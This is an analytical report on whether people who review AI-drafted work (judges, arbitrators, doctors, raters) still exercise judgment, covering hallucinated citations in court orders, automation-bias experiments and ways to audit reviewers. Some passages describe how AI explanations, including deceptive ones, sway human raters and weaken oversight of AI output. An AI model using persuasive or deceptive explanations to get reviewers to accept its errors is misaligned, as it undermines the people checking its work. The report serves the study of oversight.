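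Judges with access to JudgeGPT also submitted judgments with more text that detection software classified as AI-generated. The share was about 15 percent in the group without the tool. It was an estimated 8 percentage points higher for judges who used the tool after the targeted course and 28 points higher for those who used it after the general course. The 28-point estimate is very imprecise, and a joint test could not rule out that both differences were due to chance. Even in the group without JudgeGPT, more than half said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week.

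### What the judges asked for

The researchers used the platform's chat logs to see what judges wanted from it. They had a language model sort the conversations by the judge's main purpose, based only on the judge's prompts.

| Purpose | Share of prompts | What it covers | Example |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Seeking information | Nearly 60% | Questions about the law in general | How long is the time limit for a review application? |
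| Task the judge has specified | About 20% | Writing or editing to a conclusion the judge has already reached | The defendant is acquitted, so draft the order |
| Substantive delegation | About 20% | Choosing the outcome, supplying the reasons or writing the judgment from bare facts | Should this man accused of smuggling get bail? |

In a few percent of prompts, judges asked for feedback on their own work or made unclear requests. In one logged prompt, a judge summarised a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

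These categories describe judges' requests, which don't show whether the judges ceded judgment. The judge in the brothers' case may have read the answer as sceptically as a good judge reads a clerk's memorandum. Another judge might ask about a time limit, get the wrong number and dismiss a valid claim because of it. This would count as a request for information, even though the tool's answer had in effect decided the case. A judge who seems to have already reached a conclusion may have got it from ChatGPT a few minutes earlier.

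Targeted training changed how judges used the tool. They asked for help improving a text or summarising a document more often than judges who had taken the general course. They also asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which a model is more likely to answer with invented law. The researchers also think the training encouraged judges to make the decision themselves and then have the tool carry it out, but they give no number for this effect.

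Training also made judges use the tool far more, so they could delegate a smaller share of decisions without delegating fewer. Assignment to the targeted course added about 212 prompts per judge, compared with 25 for the general course. If the targeted course had halved the share of prompts that delegated the decision, say from 20 to 10 percent, judges assigned to it would still have delegated about four times as often as those assigned to the general course.

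The steady appeal rate does not show whether judges kept exercising their own judgment. About 98% of resolved cases were not appealed, and the appeals that were filed went to other judges in the same district courts. Mehmood and colleagues say it may take several years to learn whether higher courts reverse more of these decisions. People appeal when they can afford to and see a mistake worth contesting, and a fluent judgment that leaves out an important exhibit may look harder to contest than a poorly written one. Even a complete count of reversals would measure only errors, so it would not identify a judge who signed sound drafts without reading them.

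The evidence on writing quality has the same limitation. An AI model compared each judge's judgments from before and after the course and rated the later ones better in about 59 percent of comparisons for trained judges, against 42 percent for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model about 71 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other, so its ratings are a reasonable measure of how good a judgment looks to an expert. But the model compared the judgments without the case files, and an omission can be detected only by checking the file. The judges also supplied the texts themselves, and this part of the analysis included at most 259 judges. Comparing the tool's drafts with the judgments that judges then signed would give better evidence of how closely they read the drafts.

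### Rulings based on things that did not exist

In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out serious errors. According to MeriTalk, an order by Henry Wingate in Mississippi named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case. A ruling by Julien Neals in New Jersey attributed invented quotations to the defendants. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that both judges told the Senate their staff had used AI. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity "as a foundational drafting assistant", according to Fox News' *Federal judges acknowledge court ruling errors*. A law student interning for Neals had used ChatGPT for research without permission.

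Neither ruling went through the judge's usual review, according to Reuters (2025), and Neals said that his office had released a draft by mistake. The two cases therefore show that a federal court can issue a ruling under a judge's name without the checks that the judge relies on. They don't show that judges studied a convincing draft and were misled by it.

Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites. Printing should expose an invented case, because there would be nothing to print. It would not have caught the four declarations, which someone would have had to look for in the court file. Neals now requires several levels of review and has put his ban on AI in writing. He had previously only told staff about the ban, and the intern broke it. A stricter ban may deter the next intern, or it may just make them less likely to admit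 using AI.

State judges in the United States often ask a lawyer for one side to write a proposed order, which the judge then signs. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge refused to reopen a divorce, and the wife appealed. The Court of Appeals of Georgia found that the judge's order relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). Freed (2025), in *Georgia Court Confronts Lawyer's Apparent Use of AI*, reports that two invented citations passed from the lawyer's filings into the order, and that the lawyer cited more invented cases on appeal.

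In May 2026 Georgia's supreme court set aside an order denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder. The trial court had used a prosecutor's brief that cited non-existent cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026). The supreme court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In June, Georgia's appeals court called it "regrettable" that another trial judge had signed an order drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer that contained invented authorities. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, writes that there is "nothing new" about this sequence of events. He had already covered a case in which a litigant lost the right to complain about invented cases.

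An invented case tests a judge much as a planted error would. If the ruling depends on the case, the error is material, and anyone with access to a legal database can find it within minutes. A judge who signs such an order has stopped exercising judgment on that point of law, though they may have weighed the facts carefully. These examples don't show how often judges miss invented cases, because a case that a judge catches in a draft never reaches an order.

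This kind of evidence will probably also become scarcer. As AI systems invent fewer cases, judges will sign fewer orders that cite fake ones, even if they read the drafts no more carefully than before.

### Arbitrators accused of using AI

The first American challenge to an arbitrator's use of AI left the issue undecided. A customer named LaPaglia lost an arbitration claim against Valve, a video game company, and asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* says that the arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. He had reportedly mentioned that he had previously used ChatGPT for writing and that he wanted to finish before a trip.

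These allegations vary in strength. A person can write 29 pages in fifteen days. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), LaPaglia's lawyers also had a clerk ask ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written one paragraph, and it replied that features such as awkward phrasing suggested AI. That reply is weak evidence, since people also write awkwardly. The strongest allegation was that the award stated facts about the games market that nobody had put in evidence or argued. But a human arbitrator could have added those facts from memory, which would be a different fault.

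The court dismissed the case in December 2025 without considering any of this. It lacked jurisdiction because the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the required $75,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

A Canadian court did address the question in April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. A care facility operator claimed about $1.2 million for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing and dismissed the claim because the operator had missed a contractual deadline. His award cited court decisions and legal scholarship that did not exist.

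Judge Martin Sheehan of the Superior Court of Quebec first rejected the argument that the deadline was unlawful. He noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar one and that, in any case, a court may not annul an award merely for a legal error. Jeanniot's result may therefore have been right, but Sheehan still annulled the award. The invented sources were central to the award's reasoning, according to BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026). *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) quotes Sheehan's finding that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power".

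Sheehan's reasons resemble Posner's argument about judges who only edit. Sheehan quoted an observation from an earlier Quebec ruling that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write reasons for it. He still allowed arbitrators to use clerks and research assistants, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting. Using AI was not in itself a ground for annulment (Aceris Law, *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?*, 2026). Jeanniot's fault was relying on invented material without verifying it.

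Russia lost this kind of argument in the Yukos case because it could not show that the arbitrators had failed to check their assistant's drafts. The Quebec court had that proof because Jeanniot would have found that the invented sources did not exist if he had looked them up. If his software had cited real cases, the operator would have had little basis for a challenge, even if Jeanniot had read the draft no more closely.

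Professional guidelines, like the rules on human tribunal secretaries, let AI assist an arbitrator but not decide. They differ in the details, which Aceris Law compares. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advises against giving AI any legal analysis that could influence a decision, and asks arbitrators to stop using a tool if the parties object. The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center forbids arbitrators from delegating any part of their personal mandate, but does not generally require them to disclose their use of AI. For American labour disputes, the National Academy of Arbitrators requires disclosure when AI does research, summarises evidence or drafts an award, and requires both sides' consent when it helps with the decision itself. These rules depend heavily on the arbitrator's honesty, because the parties do not see what the arbitrator types into a chatbot.

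### An award drafted by AI with the parties' consent

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which supplied the arbitrator in LaPaglia's case, now offers a procedure in which AI openly writes the first draft. Both parties must agree to it. In February 2026 the service handled only construction disputes that arbitrators can decide from documents, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026), and the AAA planned to extend it. It trained the system on the reasoning in more than 1,500 of its construction cases.

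In AI-led arbitration at the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the parties submit their arguments and evidence online, and an AI system summarises them. Each party can check the summary and comment on it. The system also selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's list, and either party can reject that person for bias or similar reasons. According to Dechert, a law firm, the arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, then directs the system to produce a legal analysis and a draft award. The AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) allow the arbitrator to "approve, edit, or rewrite any part" of the draft before signing it. The award is normally due within five business days after the deadline for comments.

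Letting the parties check the summary improves on the procedure in McQueen's case, where the minister read only a summary that officials had written. The parties know their own documents and have a strong reason to complain if one is missing. But they do not see the draft award, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. If the system summarises a contract accurately and then misapplies it, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes final.

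The most useful evidence would be how often arbitrators change the drafts and what they change, but no such data appears to be public. The AAA reports that early tests resolved disputes 20 to 25 percent faster and cut costs by at least 35 percent. These figures don't show whether the savings came from better software or from arbitrators doing less. The AAA should be able to measure how much arbitrators change, since its own platform produces the draft and delivers the signed award. If they almost never changed anything, even in difficult cases, the AAA would have reason to investigate.

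The parties have little chance of finding out whether the arbitrator read the AI's draft. The rules call for only brief reasons, in which few mistakes would show, and the parties promise never to call the arbitrator as a witness. They can't easily complain that an AI system made what the rules call a "preliminary decision", because they consented to that. But the rules also say that the arbitrator will review the decision and revise it as needed, so the parties have not consented to an arbitrator who approves it unread.

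### How far the comparison with clerks holds

Defenders of AI drafting argue that judges and arbitrators have always relied on others. Aceris Law notes that an arbitrator still decides a case personally when a tribunal secretary has reviewed the authorities and summarised the arguments, and suggests that the same can be true of some uses of AI. That is correct, but the long history of signing other people's drafts does not show that the practice is safe, because that history includes the Louisiana petitions.

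A clerk who reads a file can also notice a problem that nobody asked about, such as an unsigned contract. JudgeGPT could not do this if a judge typed in only a legal question, because it received the question and some passages of law but not the file. The AAA's system, by contrast, receives everything that the parties submit, and a good model given a whole file might find more problems than a tired clerk would. A judge needs to know what the tool was given before assuming that a file has no problems because the draft mentions none.

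A clerk can object to a judge's conduct or report it to someone else, as Jerrold Peterson did in Louisiana. Peterson did so only after the judges had moved to dismiss him, so the possibility that a clerk will speak up is a weak safeguard. An AI tool that can communicate only with the judge lacks even this safeguard, because a judge who signs its drafts without reading them will not see any warnings in them.

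Mistakes could also spread further if every court used the same AI model. If one of the 519 clerks in the Dutch study misunderstands a deadline, the mistake mostly stays in that clerk's drafts, and other clerks' drafts will contradict it. A shared model could repeat its mistake wherever the question came up. There might be no conflicting judgments to alert anyone, and appeal judges who consulted the same model might confirm the error. However, once someone discovers the mistake, the model's operator can correct it for every court and search old drafts for it, which nobody could do with the habits of 519 clerks.

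Judges get to know a clerk's habits over the years, but they have less chance to learn how software behaves when it keeps changing. JudgeGPT switched to a newer model in August 2024, five months after the first judges began using the tool, so whatever they had learned about its weaknesses may no longer have applied.

Courts may not be able to choose between clerks and AI, because clerks use AI too. Judges Wingate and Neals each employed someone they could question and hold accountable, but that person still passed on AI mistakes. A judge who trusts a draft because a familiar clerk prepared it now has to ask whether the clerk wrote it and, if not, whether the clerk checked it.

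## How strongly does an AI recommendation pull a reviewer?

When a judge signs an order that cites an invented case, nobody knows what the judge would have written without the draft. Experiments can answer that kind of question because the researcher controls the advice. In the fullest design, the researcher randomly assigns participants to work alone, get a correct recommendation, or get a deliberately wrong one. If the people with wrong advice do worse than the people with none, the advice caused the extra mistakes.

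Some studies have no group working without AI advice and compare people given wrong advice only with people given correct advice. These studies are weaker evidence that wrong advice misleads reviewers. A doctor given wrong advice may do worse than her colleagues because it misled her, or just because she didn't get the correct advice that helped them.

### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten. A third of the participants worked alone. The rest could ask ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, each time with a short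 rationale.

People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, so wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 14 percentage points. But they opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles. If the chat affected only the people who opened it, wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points among those who saw them.

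Participants who consulted ChatGPT followed its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. That figure overstates the pull, because many people give the same wrong answers unaided. Access to ChatGPT also made people more confident (77 out of 100, against 65 for those working alone), even though about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their accuracy figures are strong evidence that AI answers sway people but weaker evidence that people barely scrutinize them, because a participant who read the rationale and found it convincing would have given the same answer as one who copied it without reading.

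### Doctors with faulty advice

Doctors also follow wrong advice, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the doctors chose to look at the recommendations.

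Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received some faulty advice. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group.

The trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so some of the gap may reflect help that the second group didn't get. But only half of that group's cases came with errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average suggests. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't be used to judge whether it helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Wrong recommendations pushed accuracy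 significantly below it.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI recommendations. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

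### Explanations

In most of the recent experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. This happened even though an explanation should help a reviewer, since a bad argument is easier to attack than a conclusion given without reasons.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to a social venture competition run by MIT Solve. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, and some also saw a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19 percent more likely than those working alone to decide as it recommended. The rationales increased compliance further but did not improve the decisions.

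Both groups with AI made better decisions than the people working alone, so following the recommendations helped on balance. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the rationales led screeners to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance. The rationales also made screeners less likely to override the AI when it was wrong.

An earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), found that rationales raised compliance by 12 points for subjective criteria but made no significant difference for objective ones. A plausible reason is that screeners can check a factual claim against the application but have nothing to check an opinion against. Experts complied as much as everyone else, but the experts included anyone who worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, so some may have known little about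 health.

The same version used mouse tracking to measure how closely screeners engaged with the AI's output. When the AI recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, the screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Closer reading may have led them to find mistakes, or they may have read more closely because they already disagreed.

Other studies have found a similar pattern:

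- Marusich and Dhooghe (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found evidence that written explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions. Making the explanations more or less persuasive had no meaningful effect on accuracy.
- Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, tested 589 people and found that deceptive AI explanations persuaded them more than honest ones.
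- Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. A wrong AI diagnosis reduced lay participants' accuracy by 14.6 percent on its own and by 21.1 percent with an explanation. Primary care doctors were much harder to mislead, and explanations made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

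At least one study is a clear exception. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who saw only the answer got 27.5 percent of the questions right, while those who also saw the AI's explanation got 47.5 percent right. The explanations also made people more likely to accept correct answers. The reported statistics imply fewer than a hundred participants across four groups, so the exact figures are uncertain.

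The difference may lie in how hard an explanation is to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research suggesting that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the AI's argument and find its errors, but a lay person can't do the same with an explanation of a photograph of a mole. By this reasoning, an explanation that cites page 14 of a case file should help a reviewer who has the file open and may mislead one who doesn't.

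Showing reviewers arguments for and against the AI's answer may also help. In *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026), only these arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations and the AI's written reasoning made people more likely to accept its answers, whether they were right or wrong.

### People who check AI answers

AI companies pay people to rate their models' answers, and they increasingly give these raters AI help. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

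Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the problem at the same company. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant could search the web, select quotations as evidence, explain its reasoning, give a verdict and state its confidence. The researchers set up ten groups of about 72 raters. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output.

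The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence in its verdict. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with the assistant's reasoning did significantly worse than raters working alone. So did raters who saw it with a confidence score, even though that score was always low. The researchers had warned all the raters that the assistant could be wrong. Showing the verdict by itself had no statistically clear effect.

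Search results and quotations worked best, raising accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On sentences it had got wrong, raters scored 64.0 percent with the evidence and 61.5 percent without it, a difference too small to count as an improvement. The errors were the assistant's own, not planted ones, and the unaided scores suggest that people also found those sentences harder. Each form of help therefore needs to be compared with an unaided group judging the same sentences.

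The debate format that worked in *Evaluating the False Trust* helped little here. Raters who saw one argument for a sentence's accuracy and one against it did about as well as raters with no help, perhaps because they ignored both arguments.

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to assess. AI highlighting of relevant text cut the time they needed by about 30 percent without reducing the measured quality of their work, while one-sentence AI summaries made no difference. The researchers did not report planting errors, so we can't tell whether students would have noticed an important passage that the software failed to highlight.

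There is less evidence on programmers who review AI-written code. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI system that looks for mistakes in code, outperformed individual reviewers, but reviewers who used it did no better than the system alone. Osmani (2026) argues in *Cognitive Surrender* that most software engineers now slip from delegating work to accepting it unchecked without noticing, though this is one engineer's opinion rather than a measurement. Unlike judges, programmers can check the AI's work by running the code, but a test catches only the faults that someone thought to test for.

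### Time pressure, money and trust

Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments to see what changes how often people follow AI answers. In the first, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, their accuracy was 32.6 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for participants with no time limit. But participants who consulted ChatGPT followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72 percent) as without it (75 percent).

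Hurried reviewers may still defer more than others. In this experiment, asking the chatbot used up some of the 30 seconds, but in an office the draft is already on the screen, and approving it is usually the fastest option.

In the other experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table compares their results with those of the group that got neither rewards nor feedback, and with those of the original experiment.

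| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bonus and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected the wrong answers they consulted, from 20 to 42 percent. But accuracy rose by only about 15 points on puzzles with wrong advice, compared with about 22 points on puzzles without AI. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group given the bonus and feedback, and by about 12 points in the other group. Each person solved only one puzzle without AI, so the difference between those two drops could be chance, but there is no sign that motivation made the drop smaller. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.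 The feedback let participants discover that the chatbot was often wrong, whereas few reviewers learn so quickly whether they approved a mistake.

People were more likely to follow wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) describes a similar result from a Microsoft survey, in which workers who were more confident in generative AI reported doing less critical thinking. But people are poor judges of their own attention, and workers may reasonably think less about tasks that the AI does well.

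### When following the AI is right

These experiments concentrate on wrong advice, which makes deference look worse than it usually is. If the AI in Shaw and Nave's first experiment is right with probability p, people with access to it should do better than people working alone whenever:

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8

Access to the chatbot raises people's average accuracy if the chatbot is right more than about 36 percent of the time, assuming that people treat it the same way whatever its record. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half of the time, and access to it still raised average accuracy from about 46 to 51 percent. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

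On some tasks, AI is now far better than the people who might check it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that human experts answer roughly 65 percent of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the leading 2026 model scores about 94 percent. If both figures held for the same questions, the model would be right in at least five out of six cases where only one of the two was right. An expert who overruled it at every disagreement would mostly replace right answers with wrong ones.

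Doctors sometimes ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the physicians with access scored a median of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it. Access helped very little, even though the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access may have distrusted the model or asked it the wrong questions. Medical Economics reports that people distrusted and overrode algorithms in roughly 75 percent of studies on the subject, and that highly trained experts did so most.

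Overrides can also bring in preferences the organisation would not defend. Nielsen and colleagues describe a Virginia programme that gave judges risk scores to use in sentencing. The judges departed from the scores to be more lenient with young defendants and less lenient with Black defendants.

So deferring to the AI is a fault only when the reviewer ignores evidence they had. A Nevada referee may be right to trust the software's reading of a statute, but would be wrong to sign a draft that a dated receipt in the file contradicts. A referee who follows the AI in every case may produce better results than one working alone, but the organisation would get the same results without a referee.

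Jain and colleagues combined AI and human judgment by letting the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and giving people only the 280 uncertain ones, about 15 percent of the total. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when raters judged the uncertain sentences using search results and quotations. This worked because people were better than the AI on those sentences, and the AI's confidence was a fairly reliable guide to where people would do better. But nobody checked the other 85 percent, so any mistakes the AI made there went uncorrected.

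### Losing the skill

A reviewer who follows a wrong recommendation may still be able to do the work, in which case removing the recommendation restores their accuracy at once. A reviewer who has lost the skill will miss the mistake even when they look for it, and removing the AI will reveal that loss but not fix it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find these growths. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from about 28 to 22 percent. The study did not assign the AI at random, so changes in the patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

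MIT Media Lab's *AI's impact on cognitive ability* describes a four-week study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real. They were 21 percent more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the end they had become worse at the task without it. The study was small, but its task is closer to reviewing AI output than colonoscopy is.

Reviewers can also improve with practice. Over successive rounds of the Google DeepMind study, the accuracy of raters working alone rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The researchers drew the raters for each round from the same pool, so the rise may have come from weaker raters dropping out. By the last round, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the assistant's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. A company that tested the assistant only at the start would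 have missed this change.

### Months of routine approval

The doctors in the Pakistani trial worked for 75 minutes, and the Google DeepMind raters for at most three hours at a time. None of them approved several thousand sound drafts in a row. Wrong advice was also far more common than in most real work, at about half of the answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments and 30 percent of the later suggestions in the mammography study. A reviewer whose system errs once in a hundred cases has much less reason to stay alert, so the experiments may understate the pull.

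Participants also had no quota and no manager who wanted the queue cleared, and no patient or claimant would suffer from their mistakes. The lack of pressure should make people defer less to the AI, and the lack of consequences should make them defer more. A laboratory result can't show which matters more in a given office.

Some evidence from American criminal courts suggests that a recommendation's pull can weaken with time. Many of these courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Nielsen and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which the scores' effect on decisions shrank over time, probably because judges returned to their old ways of working. Another study estimated that about half of the practitioners required to use such tools complied only formally and often made decisions inconsistent with the result. But a risk score is much easier to ignore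 than a finished draft, because a judge who rejects a draft has to write another one.

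## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers still judge?

Most experiments on AI advice lasted a few hours and used invented tasks. An organisation can't learn from them whether its own reviewers still catch errors after a year of routine approvals, so it has to test its reviewers itself. The easiest measures use data the software already records, but they are the least informative. Better measures require someone to prepare drafts with deliberate errors or decide real cases a second time.

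### Override rates

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, and most published rates are low. An outside audit cited by the EDPS found that police in Spain follow VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend as low, medium or high. Staff can change the rating before it reaches the judge who decides on parole. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, says in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the staff's decision matches the tool's "in 95% of cases, if not more". Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, reports him as saying that staff change the rating in only 1 percent of cases. Both statements could be true, but the first allows an override rate of up to 5 percent, five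 times the second. Gemma Galdón, the head of Eticas, a firm that was planning to audit the tool, told Pascual that if staff can use the rating as they see fit, some will simply approve it.

A low override rate is suspicious only if the tool makes many mistakes that a reviewer could catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and says that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". That rule works for a draft that contradicts its file, but it doesn't work well for predictions. AlgorithmWatch describes an analysis in which more than four in five of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending turned out wrong, and Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, note that outside audits also found a high rate of missed reoffenders.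 But nobody could have told from the prisoners' files exactly which predictions would fail, so we can't expect staff to have overridden four in five.

A low override rate can also mean that overriding is difficult. Polish employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three categories. Clerks were supposed to treat the result as advice, but according to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*, the rules made it hard to change a person's category. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used its result as one part of a wider assessment. Sometimes clerks changed the category to suit what the job seeker wanted, but such an override doesn't show that the clerk had found a mistake.

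The same people can also have very different override rates for different tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the tool's proposed plans. Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click without reading. However, the users are clearly willing to refuse some proposals. Plans are partly a matter of taste, while most commands are routine and safe, so a careful user might well approve 97 percent of the commands.

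Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers A and B each review them all and override 40. A reads the files to decide which drafts to override, while B picks them at random. For the table, suppose also that overriding a wrong draft corrects it and overriding a good one spoils it.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drafts overridden | 0 | 40 | 40 |
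| Wrong drafts corrected | 0 | 35 | about 2 |
| Good drafts spoiled | 0 | 5 | about 38 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 50 | 20 | about 86 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 4 percent, but B does more harm than having no reviewer. Few real reviewers override at random, but their overrides don't necessarily help. *Risk Assessment Overrides* examined American federal officers who supervise people after a conviction and may override a risk tool's categories. Their overrides did not improve the tool's predictions.

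To tell A from B, a manager needs to know what share of the wrong drafts each one caught (70 percent for A, 4 percent for B) and what share of the good drafts each one spoiled (0.5 percent for A, 4 percent for B). The second figure matters more as the AI improves. If only 5 of the next 1,000 drafts are wrong and A performs as before, A will catch three or four of them but spoil about five good ones. The agency would end up with six or seven wrong decisions, compared with five without A.

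An override log can supply part of this information. The ICO expects organisations to record each override and the reasons for it, and a senior colleague could check whether a sample of them were right. But the errors a reviewer missed are in the approved drafts, which nobody rechecks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in random subsets of AI-generated work, recording whether a person reviewed each item and whether the defect was found during the review or later. The defects found later give a minimum for what reviewers missed, because some are never found.

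### Time and access logs

An agency's own software can record when a reviewer opened a draft and when they approved it, whereas judges in the Australian visa cases had to reconstruct reading times from emails. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests tracking the median review time and the length of the queue, and checking that reviewers have at least as much time as a competent person needs.

Knowing which documents a reviewer opened is more useful than knowing how often they override the AI. If a referee approves a draft that says a claimant filed late, without having opened the exhibits or seen them at the hearing, the referee could not have caught an error that only the exhibits showed. The organisation can therefore tell from the access log, but not from the override rate, that the referee ceded judgment on that point, even if the draft was right.

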